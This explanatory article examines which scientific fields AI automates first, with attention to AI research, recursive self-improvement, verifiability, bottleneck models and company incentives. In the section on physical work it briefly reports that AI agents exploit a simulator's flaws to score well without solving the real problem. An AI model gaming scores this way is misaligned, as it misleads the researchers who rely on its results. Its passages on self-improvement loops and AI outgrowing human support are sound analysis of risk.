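# The order in which AI automates scientific and engineering fields, including AI research

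## What it means to automate a research field

Research automation is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) for work that scientists and engineers would otherwise do, such as reading papers, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate parts of science, reports that it has gone further in computing and the formal sciences than in wet-lab biology, chemistry, medicine and the social sciences. The order matters because AI research makes tools that all the other fields use, so automating it early may speed up automation in the rest.

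People have made opposite guesses about when AI research will be automated. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that, because designing machines is itself intellectual work, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects this passage to today's talk of self-improving AI. Once machines can design better machines, it seems they could soon do everything else too, which would make AI development the last job people need to automate. *AI development as the first fully-automated job*, a short online essay, describes moving from this view, which once seemed obvious, to the opposite one, that AI developers will automate their own work first because they know it best.

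AI research could be both the first field to be automated and one of the last, depending on what "automate" means. AI developers might hand over most of their daily tasks before anyone else does, yet their field might be one of the last that cannot run without people.

### Tasks, jobs and fields

A task is one piece of work, such as fixing a bug or measuring a sample's melting point. A job is the set of tasks one person does. A field is all the jobs that produce its results, so chemistry includes the technician who keeps the spectrometer running as well as the professor who decides which reaction to study.

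Economists usually track automation task by task. Their standard tool in the United States is O\*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks and skills each involves. O\*NET is too coarse for AI research, according to *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Its first task for computer and information research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, with items as specific as watching a training run and catching problems as they appear.

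Success on individual tasks is weak evidence that AI can do a whole job. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on realistic work from 44 occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on this test while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. This is partly because of the test's format. Each model gets one attempt at a self-contained request, as Toner, Beers and colleagues point out in *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The model never has to build up context over weeks or improve a piece of work through several drafts. The test also leaves out deciding which task to do next, which is part of a job, and deciding which jobs should exist, which is part of a field.

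### Four senses of automation

A chemist who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar reaction is using AI. If she gives an AI agent (a model that can run programs and act over many steps) a folder of measurements and asks for a fitted curve, she has delegated a task, but she still sets the goal and judges the result. In end-to-end automation, the system carries a whole project from question to finished result with little or no human work. The field no longer needs human chemists only when good chemistry research would continue without any of them.

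Writers often switch between different meanings of automation. Toner and colleagues deliberately count any use of AI that accelerates AI research, so a chatbot that helps researchers work faster already qualifies. Others use graded scales, such as Epoch AI's, which rates each task from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up the work meaningfully, but a person mostly directs it and reviews everything; at 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request and a person approves the output; at 5, AI needs little or no human involvement.

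The survey *AutoResearch AI* rates whole research workflows from L0, where people do all the work, to L4, where AI needs no one for routine research. At L2, AI carries out the work and people verify it. The survey puts The AI Scientist at L2, even though the system goes from an idea through code and experiments to a written paper, because people must still judge whether its findings are valid and new.

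Models can also have an ability that a field does not yet use. *What will be left for us to work on?* separates four steps: models gain a capability, someone builds a product around it, early adopters learn how to work with the product, and organisations change their structure. In software, the decisive product was the coding agent. Its first users tried "vibe coding", asking loosely for a program and accepting what they got, then adopted more careful methods for production code. Two fields could have equally capable models but reach the later steps years apart.

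### Removing the people

In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, proposes a test for the strongest of the four senses. The test is how far a sector's output would fall if all the humans in it stopped working. In farming the answer has always been 100%, because even tractors and harvesters need people to operate them. Cotra guesses that giving up those machines would reduce output by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

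Cotra names three milestones on the way down from 100%, and had earlier proposed a separate definition of full automation for AI research. They run in this order:

| Threshold | What happens when the people leave |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls by less than 100%: the machines make some progress alone, however slow |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if the AI systems left instead |
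| Full automation of AI research | Progress slows by less than 25% |
| Supremacy | Output rises |

Suppose a laboratory produces 100 results a year with its staff and AI systems together, but would produce 30 with the AI alone and 20 with the staff alone. Losing the staff would reduce output by 70%, and losing the AI would reduce it by 80%. The laboratory has passed both adequacy and parity, although it would still lose most of its output without its staff. Chess has reached supremacy, since anyone trying to win as many games as possible per dollar does better without a human on the team.

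Under the 25% definition, AI research is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the number arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity. She says changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. *Full automation is a slippery metric* raises a similar worry about predictions of fully automated films, books and chief executives.

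In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that teams of agents left to themselves would likely get stuck and stop making progress within weeks. She was not sure, and she thought it would be hard to find out because no company would bother to hand its research to systems that could only just manage it. The test therefore defines "automated" clearly but provides almost no data. It can also rank fields differently from a ranking by AI use. Farming depends on machines but has never come near adequacy. A small branch of mathematics might reach it even if hardly any of its members used AI.

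Cotra applies the three milestones to both AI research and AI production, for six in total. AI production covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else that AI runs on, so it is far more physical than AI research. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree sharply about when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks that point is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never come. A research field can stop needing human researchers long before then, as long as other people keep supplying electricity.

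### The stages of a research project

Most research projects have five stages: choosing a question, designing a way to answer it, carrying out the plan, analysing the results and writing them up. Projects rarely move straight through these stages, because researchers often return to the design after a strange result.

Choosing a question and writing up the answer require no physical work, design rarely does, and analysis is mostly desk work. Fields differ most in the third stage, execution. In AI research, execution can be as simple as running the code, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), although a large training run spreads over many machines and someone has to watch for signs of failure and step in. In mathematics, execution means finding the proof. A biologist has to grow the cells and load the instrument, and in a clinical trial patients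 have to take the drug and researchers have to wait for its effects. AI research also involves some physical work, since computing clusters need repair, and Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of better hardware as part of the field.

A second distinction is between carrying out research and directing it. Toner and colleagues separate the typical tasks of research engineers, who write the code for an experiment, fix bugs and keep the experiment running, from those of research scientists, who form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power among projects. They then rank the work in levels, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. The higher levels look harder to automate, but not impossible. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems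 predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. Full automation requires automating every level, and any stage that stays slow limits the speed of the whole project.

### Models and robots

These stages can involve general-purpose models, which handle text, code and reasoning in any field, and specialised models, which each address one scientific problem. The best-known specialised model is AlphaFold, which transformed the prediction of protein structures. *AutoResearch AI* describes this setting as relatively narrow and well specified. AlphaFold does not identify which proteins are worth studying or test what they do in a living cell. Laboratory robots carry out physical experiments. Materials scientists have begun to introduce "self-driving labs", which automate this work, though Toner and colleagues consider it unclear how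 far automated data collection can spread across fields.

Whether a field relies on specialised or general-purpose models affects the order of automation. Someone has to choose to build a specialised model for a field, and that model can put the field far ahead on one task while the rest of its work stays the same. General-purpose models become available to every field at about the same time, so where they are the main tool, a gap between two fields must come from the work itself or from how hard people have tried to apply the models.

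### AI research automation and recursive self-improvement

AI research automation is the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produce better AI. Toner and colleagues' definition covers only work that makes AI systems more capable, whereas Chan and colleagues also include research on safety and security.

Recursive self-improvement is a narrower idea, a loop in which AI systems do most or all of the work of building their successors. Whether it has started depends on the definition. AISI's *Technical primer*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reserves the term for full automation without human intervention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise uses it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and the company adds, "We are not there yet". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the term to any process in which AI helps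 AI research and the improved AI then helps more. By that standard, the loop may well be running already. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists even looser uses, including a model revising its own answer before giving it.

The loop can run through an organisation of agents, people, automatic graders and computers, not only through a single program rewriting its own code, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains. The paper warns against inferring a loop from heavy AI participation alone, because each round's gains have to add to the capacity for the next. A company could delegate nearly all its coding to AI and still have no loop if the better code did not lead to AI that was better at research.

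### The position in December 2026 and the evidence on order

At the leading companies, AI agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to AISI's account of 30 November. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a September report from OpenAI that the company's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. It also reports that, by Anthropic's figures, AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, cites an OpenAI employee who described the training of new experimental models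 as largely automated, with humans directing the experiments.

Six kinds of evidence bear on which fields will be automated first, and each addresses a slightly different question. Forecasts address the order directly but depend on what each forecaster means by "automated". Usage records, which log what people ask AI systems to do, show where people use AI and what they delegate, but not whether a field could do without its people. A completed piece of work proves that AI can contribute to a real result of that kind, but usually doesn't show the failed attempts. Company reports reflect real use inside AI firms, but Toner and colleagues describe the releases as patchy and note that firms may share figures selectively to attract investment. Controlled tests are repeatable and can detect an ability before anyone adopts it, but they favour well-defined tasks. Chan and colleagues observe that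 current tests for AI research mainly cover software engineering and neglect the choice of ideas. Surveys of workers record their willingness, their worries and how much faster they feel AI makes them, which may differ from the real speed-up. Much of the closest measurement concerns AI research and software, so some of their apparent lead may exist only because they have been studied more closely.

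## Why some fields are easier to automate than others

Explanations of why AI automates some fields before others usually rest on five properties of the work: how easily people can check a result, how much data already exists, whether the work happens on a computer or in a laboratory, how much time and money an experiment takes, and how precisely people can state the goal. These properties tend to occur together. Software does well on nearly all of them and clinical medicine does badly, so comparing the two doesn't show which property matters most. Structural biology is more informative because AI has succeeded at one problem there and mostly failed at a very similar one.

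### Checkable results

In the 1980s, the best sign that computers would take over a job was that someone could write down its steps as rules, as with bookkeeping. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy argues that the best sign today is whether someone can check the result.

Some fields are easier to automate because they suit a training method called reinforcement learning. A developer gives a model a problem, such as a program to write, and the model makes many different attempts. An automatic checker, in this case a set of tests, scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely, and the cycle repeats with new problems. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, so it can become better than the people who wrote the problems. Karpathy says this works only if the model can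 start over, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. A human judge would make every cycle slower and more expensive.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turns this into a rule, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
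- many checks can run at once;
- the score closely tracks real quality;
- the score can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them.

People can sometimes create these conditions by writing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests. This takes effort, but each check afterwards takes almost none. The conditions are harder to create for other tasks. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

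Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade met the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. This supports only half of the rule, because benchmarks provide little evidence about how AI performs on tasks that are hard to check. As Wei notes, hard-to-score tests are unlikely to become popular. Skills that models learn on checkable tasks may also transfer to other work, although Karpathy thinks developers can only hope for this.

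Training on rewards also gets more expensive as tasks get longer. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote about 12,000 tokens (word fragments) for each problem from a school mathematics competition, and a later version wrote about 23,000. If the only feedback is whether the final answer is right, all that text produces a single score. A research project lasting several weeks would also produce a single score, but would cost far more.

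Checks that are quick and easy to run remain useful after training, because a system can generate thousands of candidate solutions and keep the best. Google's AlphaEvolve does this for problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven identical smaller ones. Without a check, a system can't tell which candidates to keep. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, finds that agents can often produce a piece of research before their field has a reliable way to judge it.

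A score can also measure the wrong thing. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes heavy automation as easier to defend in machine learning than in other fields, because experiments are cheap and feedback is fast. It still calls for explicit audits of the results. A benchmark result can look good because test answers leaked into the training data or because the researchers compared their method with a weak one.

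### Existing data and the case of AlphaFold

Models usually learn by imitating examples before they learn from rewards. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, much of it with comments explaining their choices. In *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…*, Stinebrickner-Kauffman describes an exception from interviews with technology workers in 2025. One startup founder was building apps for a niche platform with little public code, and AI tools wrote poor code for it. The founder could presumably test that code as easily as any other, so the likely problem was the shortage of examples. This is one anecdote about older models, but a much larger comparison in biology also suggests that the supply of examples matters.

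Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and for more than 50 years scientists had tried to predict the shape from the sequence. Finding a single structure in the laboratory takes months to years. By the time *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented the system, biologists had worked out the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, and the public Protein Data Bank held the results. AlphaFold learned mainly from these known structures, not from trial and reward. Its developers also had it predict the structures of about 350,000 further sequences, then retrained it with the predictions it was most confident in.

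Protein structure prediction also already had a fair way to score predictions. Every two years, a contest called CASP collects structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Teams predict them from the sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. In 2020 AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4). The next best method's was 2.8.

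Biologists had spent decades doing the slow laboratory work before anyone trained AlphaFold, so predicting protein structures was an entirely digital problem with a precise goal. A single problem can therefore be automated early while the rest of its field stays slow. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) uses AlphaFold to illustrate what he calls the "Hassabis Hypothesis", after the founder of DeepMind, which holds that AI excels at problems with too many possibilities to search exhaustively, a clear objective, and either enough data or a way to simulate it.

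AI predicts the structure of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, less well than that of proteins because the data are missing. CASP added RNA structures in 2022, and many teams tried to adapt the methods that had worked for proteins. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2024 round, predictions for most single proteins were about as accurate as experimental error allows us to measure. Almost all RNA predictions were poor unless scientists already knew a related structure, and deep learning did no better than traditional methods. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* reports that automated methods also still did worse than the best groups of human experts.

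A clear goal and a good scoring contest were evidently not enough for AI to predict RNA structures as well as protein structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably that the database contains far fewer RNA structures, though RNA may also be inherently harder to predict. *Limits of deep-learning-based RNA prediction methods* supports the first explanation, since the models it tested succeeded mainly on RNAs that resembled ones already solved.

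### Physical work, cost and time

A general-purpose model can write and run code for any field, but a laboratory robot usually does one kind of work. *Automating the practice of science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) points to Moravec's paradox, the observation that movement and perception are often harder to automate than abstract reasoning. Laboratory equipment also often costs millions of dollars and rarely transfers between fields. Materials scientists have been able to adapt relatively little from drug discovery, which automated earlier. *Virtual Laboratories* (Sevilla-Salcedo, Tiihonen and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that even the best "robot scientists" do narrowly defined tasks and need substantial engineering for each new discipline. Laboratory fields will therefore probably automate one procedure at a time.

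Even a perfect robot would have to wait for some results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how much the money and time needed to test an idea vary. A new drug costs an estimated $2.6 billion to bring to market, and a promising molecule may need a decade of staged trials. Researchers breeding a drought-resistant crop have to wait for one or more growing seasons in several climates. A particle physicist may need time on the Large Hadron Collider, which many others also want to use. Digital work can be expensive too, and the paper describes the AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics as fairly capital-intensive. Unlike a growing season, however, a calculation can be shortened by using more computers.

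Slow experiments hold back automation by delaying each project and by preventing developers from using the results as a reward for training. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of scores, so it can't rely on a trial that takes five years to produce one.

Researchers can try to replace experiments with simulations or old data, but Tomašev and colleagues doubt that either is a full substitute. Medical records show what happened under past conditions, so on their own they reveal correlations, not causes. Simulations let an AI system intervene and see what changes, but they are often crude, and AI agents are good at exploiting a simulator's flaws to score well without solving the real problem. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to decide which ideas deserve a real experiment.

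### What is feasible and what scientists want

Musslick and colleagues argue that automation is limited both by what is technically feasible and by what scientists want from their work. In their account, feasibility depends on the quality of the available inputs, the difficulty of the hardware, the amount of computation a task requires, and how subjective its goal is. The first two factors largely match the properties above.

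Computation limits automation because the number of possible experiments grows exponentially with the number of choices a researcher can make. This seems to conflict with Oettl's claim that AI excels at huge searches. Musslick and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two with the example of finding equations that describe a dataset. Programs once had to test enormous numbers of equations, but a machine-learning system can learn which equations to try when large datasets are easy to obtain. A huge search is mainly an obstacle when there is neither data nor a score to guide it.

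Work is harder to automate when its goal is subjective. Two scientists may prefer different models of the same data, and they may disagree even more about which questions are new or important. A developer can write a program that measures prediction error, but not one that reliably measures importance. This problem affects every field, including mathematics, where a computer can confirm that a proof is correct without showing that the theorem was worth proving.

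The purposes of science limit how much of it scientists want to automate. Choosing research questions involves judging what society needs, and Musslick and colleagues think people should stay involved in that. Basic science also aims at human understanding. A complex model might predict which new materials are stable without showing how it reached the prediction, which could satisfy an engineer but not a physicist who wants to know why. Musslick and colleagues therefore see a stronger case for automating applied science and engineering than basic science.

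This second limit is a much weaker guide to what will happen. It gives scientists a reason to stop automating, but a company that wants a better battery has little reason to care whether anyone understands it. The limits of feasibility also change over time. The journal accepted the paper in August 2024, when most systems for discovering scientific models could only rediscover known results.

### The bottleneck formula

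A simple formula shows how much the slow steps of a project matter:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Here *a* is the share of the project's time that AI can take over, and *k* is how many times faster AI does that share. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer system.

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. The project then takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3. If AI can do only 40 days' worth ten times faster, the project takes 4 + 60 = 64 days, a speed-up of about 1.6. If AI did its share instantly, the speed-ups would be 10 and about 1.7.

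In the slower project, making the AI infinitely fast instead of ten times faster would add almost nothing. Extending the original AI to another 10 days' worth of work would help more, raising the speed-up from 1.6 to 1.8. In fields with a lot of physical work, the range of steps AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that a laboratory can't compensate for a slow step by spending more on it. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a more general model. Progress depends on an average of the amounts of work done on all the tasks:

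progress ∝ (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

In this expression *r* is the output of each task, and θ describes how well one task can substitute for another. At θ = 1 this is the ordinary average, so doing more of one task fully makes up for doing less of another. When θ is below zero, the tasks with the lowest output have the most influence on the result, and if any task has zero output there is no progress. Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1, the harmonic mean. If two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1 and one of them rises without limit, the ordinary average also rises without limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

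Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields that found θ below zero in all of them and around −1 in the median field. That study looked at differences between people on research teams, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. But Jones also points out that computers have made statistical calculations vastly faster without speeding up our understanding of the economy to a similar degree.

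Jones's model lets a laboratory move its money to where it helps most. If steps that account for a share *s* of the budget become almost free, the maximum speed-up at θ = −1 is 1/(1 − s)², compared with 1/(1 − s) if the money stays where it was. One factor of 1/(1 − s) comes from the time those steps no longer take, and the other from spending the savings on the remaining steps. If a third of the budget goes on machines and all of them become infinitely productive, progress becomes 2.25 times faster instead of 1.5 times. If AI can replace only half of the machines' work, because the rest needs microscopes, buildings or particle accelerators, progress becomes 1.44 times faster.

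The potential gains are much larger when AI also takes over human tasks. Under the same budget assumption, Jones calculates that infinitely capable AI could make progress up to 225 times faster if it took over 90% of the tasks people now do, but only 4 times faster if it took over 25%. Jones therefore expects that superintelligent AI could enormously accelerate pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, while drug development and particle physics might speed up only modestly.

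### Reorganising research around AI

The main objection to this account is that it treats the steps of research as fixed, when scientists could redesign their projects around what AI does well. Musslick and colleagues suggest that a field able to collect data cheaply could replace many rounds of small experiments with one huge dataset and have machine learning search it for a model. This works only if the scientists know in advance which conditions to vary and the system they study stays stable. Tomašev and colleagues describe automated laboratories and contract research firms that could let an AI agent order an experiment much as a programmer calls a piece of software. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes translating scientific arguments into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A person would still approve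 or reject each assumption, because the computer can confirm only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

*AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) reports that biologists have already built new workflows around AlphaFold's predictions and use the predictions to speed up experiments that determine protein structures. They still compare the predictions with experimental results.

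Reorganisation seems to help much more when it makes the slow step itself cheaper than when it improves only the steps around it. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, which made a formerly scarce kind of data abundant. But the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, according to research that Tomašev and colleagues cite, despite advances in computational drug design and automated screening. These tools mostly helped to find candidates, while clinical trials remained a major part of the cost. Better AI could even make trials harder to run if it produces treatments tailored to small groups of patients, because each trial would have fewer people to recruit from.

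Scientists can also avoid slow steps by choosing different questions, and some evidence suggests they do. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but papers using AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. Data availability seemed to explain much of where scientists used AI, while funding priorities had almost no relationship with it. The narrowing is small, AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, and most of the period came before large language models, so the pattern could change. If it continues, a field could appear to automate quickly partly because its scientists have moved to questions with plenty of data and left the ones that need slow experiments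 for later.

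## The argument that AI developers automate their own work first

A field can be easy to automate and still wait years if nobody makes the effort. AI companies choose which skills to train into their models, so their priorities affect the order too. The case for AI developers going first, as the essay *AI development as the first fully-automated job* makes it, comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

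1. Current AI methods need a lot of data, and data about other fields could take a long time to arrive, even if AI collects it automatically.
2. AI developers may need help from people in those fields, who may stall for as long as they can because they fear for their skills.
3. People who work in AI accept the risk to their own skills and automate whatever they can.
4. They know AI development better than any other field.
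5. AI development therefore receives the biggest effort.

AI developers would automate their own work first because they are willing to and understand it well, while other fields have reluctant workers and data that is slow to collect. The argument can hold even if only one set of reasons is true. Even if biologists were eager to automate biology, AI developers would still understand their own work better than biology.

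The essay also assumes that the field with the biggest automation effort will be fully automated first. In its scenario, people and models improve the models together, the models then take over more of the ideas and design, and one agent finally understands enough of the process to do all of it. But a big effort could automate most of the work and then stall if the last few tasks are much harder than the rest. The premises therefore support early delegation more strongly than early full automation.

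Not every AI developer is willing to automate their own work first. According to the newsletter Import AI, about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists and cofounders, have asked the US government to support ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

### Why companies would want to automate AI research

Top AI researchers are expensive and rare. Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* mentions reports that Meta offered $100 million signing bonuses to lure researchers from rivals. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought told the magazine that perhaps only "double digits" of people drive the biggest innovations. A company with an AI system as good as one of them could run thousands or millions of copies. If the first capable systems are costly to run, it also makes sense to use them where human labour costs the most.

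Reasoning ability matters more in research than in most jobs. One excellent idea can be worth more than a hundred average ones, and a bad idea in AI research usually leads only to a failed experiment. A model that is often wrong and occasionally brilliant could be useful in AI research long before hospitals would allow it to perform surgery. AI research also has few rules that require a human to do the work.

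Models may not need to be brilliant to automate AI research. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes most progress in AI as methodical engineering, in which researchers take a working system, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks it could advance the field more slowly without them.

### Paleka's argument from the race

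In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), the AI researcher Daniel Paleka makes the stronger claim that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research, and that to a first approximation it has no reason yet to automate anything else, except to earn money or attract investors and staff. He argues that a company that speeds up its own research can use the gains to speed it up again, so skills in other fields can wait until this stops working.

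In another post, Paleka explains that an AI company has unusual control over this process because it can do things that a whole economy can't do quickly. It knows which steps slow it down and can train models to help with them. It can also record what its researchers do at their computers, train models to imitate them, and simply decide to move money and staff to the project.

The companies' stated goals mostly fit this account. Clark cites OpenAI's plan for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers, and a startup called Recursive Superintelligence that raised $500 million to automate AI research. Google DeepMind says only that alignment research should be automated "when feasible".

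Developers' choices matter more now than they did a few years ago. By Paleka's account, companies trained models on ever more internet text from about 2019 to 2023, and the models improved at nearly everything, whether or not anyone had planned it. Now improvements come increasingly from carefully chosen data and practice problems. Reed (2026) reports in *The Goodhart Singularity* that at Mechanize, a startup that sells such problems, one engineer spends about a week building a training environment to fix a single observed failure in a leading model. If models gain skills in such small steps, the order depends heavily on which failures engineers decide to fix.

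Paleka infers from the race that AI research will automate gradually and other fields more abruptly. Companies are always looking for ways to speed up AI research, so they have probably already used the easy ones, and further gains take work. In other fields, easy gains accumulate because nobody is looking for them. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research, followed by rapid automation once companies turn to those tasks. A teacher or novelist would then see a more sudden change than an AI researcher.

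This inference works best for fields that have little in common with AI research. Companies also train models on mathematics, computer security and general software engineering, because those skills help with AI research. AI should therefore improve more steadily at mathematics than at writing novels, even if no AI company cares much about mathematics for its own sake.

AI companies won't put equal effort into automating every part of AI research. Paleka lists tasks that companies have good reason to automate early, including turning instructions into code, running experiments, checking for bugs and flagging anything that looks wrong. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and companies can easily produce training examples for them. Judging which ideas are worth pursuing is much harder to train, because the evidence arrives long after the idea, so a company could make its researchers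 much faster without coming close to replacing them.

### A simple priority rule

A simple rule combines these incentives:

priority = V × p − C

Here *V* is what success would be worth to the company, *p* is the chance of success and *C* is the cost of trying. Familiarity lowers the cost, so let *C* = *B* × (1 − *f*), where *B* is what an outsider would spend and *f* is the share of *B* the company saves because it already has the data, the experts and somewhere to test the result.

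Suppose an AI company has to choose between automating its own research and automating drug discovery. The numbers are invented:

| | AI research | Drug discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success (*V*) | 100 | 150 |
| Chance of success (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Cost to an outsider (*B*) | 40 | 40 |
| Share saved by familiarity (*f*) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Priority | 50 − 10 = 40 | 60 − 40 = 20 |

Automating drug discovery would bring AI developers a larger reward than automating their own work, but it is less likely to succeed, partly because much of the work is physical. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six, including just one of the five most important, can be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials.

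AI research comes first in this example because AI developers are familiar with it. Without that familiarity, AI research would score 50 − 40 = 10, and drug discovery would come first. AI research stays ahead only if familiarity reduces its cost by more than a quarter.

The order can also reverse if a better next model is worth less. Suppose that 30 of the 100 points of value come from saving on researchers' salaries and 70 from getting a better model sooner. If the value of getting a better model sooner fell below 30 points, drug discovery would come first. Drug discovery would have to be worth more than 200 points to overtake AI research on value alone.

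A pharmaceutical company would fill in the table differently, since it knows drug discovery well and gains little from better AI research. Most organisations would probably prefer to automate the work they know. AI companies can train the models themselves, but that advantage matters less when a chemist can adapt a general-purpose model cheaply.

### Broad automation or research

Epoch AI argues that most of the value of AI will come from automating ordinary work across the economy. In the United States, research and development accounted for only about 20% of the growth in output per hour worked since 1988. Roughly half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge. Americans spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. A company that wants to create the most economic value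 should therefore automate ordinary jobs, especially since firms capture little of the value of their own research.

AI researchers are a particularly small market. Even with high salaries, a few thousand people can't provide the revenue that AI companies hope for. Anthropic, for example, planned to tell investors that it saw more than $30 trillion in potential, as Jackson, Ford and Irwin reported in *Think people hate AI now?* (2026).

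But an AI company can make money from automated AI research without selling it, by using it to build a better model and selling that. Most of the revenue could come from office work even if AI research were the first field to be automated. Coding agents also both speed up the company's own researchers and sell to programmers elsewhere. The need for revenue still limits Paleka's argument, because a company that neglected its customers would eventually struggle to pay for chips.

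Epoch AI's second argument is harder to answer. Researchers have to operate unfamiliar software, coordinate with colleagues and keep long projects on course, and many also handle equipment. By the time AI can do all of this, it should also be able to do many jobs that are more routine. This is a good reason to doubt that AI development will be the first job of any kind to be *fully* automated. It is a much weaker reason to think that chemistry or biology will be automated before AI research, because those fields require the same abilities and also need a laboratory.

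Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Epoch AI essay and co-founded Mechanize, also based his argument on how weak coding agents were at the time. In 2025 he told Transformer that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own, and that automating AI research would be vastly harder. The first claim is now out of date. Clark reports that the best score on SWE-Bench, a test that uses real software problems, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also found in 2026 that coding agents had improved faster than it had expected.

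High SWE-Bench scores exaggerate the change somewhat. Reed notes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Erdil's second claim remains open because no company has yet shown that it can do without its researchers.

### Scarce computing power

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and automated researchers would need more computers to run on. If chips are scarce, adding researchers may achieve little. Davidson, who takes the possibility of runaway progress seriously, told Transformer that this was the strongest objection to it.

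How much automating research would speed up AI progress depends on whether clever ideas can replace experiments. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate for AI research, so it uses one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, a measure of how easily one replaces the other, is about 0.7. In Jones's formula for research progress, that corresponds to θ ≈ −0.43. If research effort and computing power count equally and the supply of chips stays fixed, even unlimited effort would make progress only about five times faster. Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, but Epoch AI also notes that computing power for AI experiments and software efficiency have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter.

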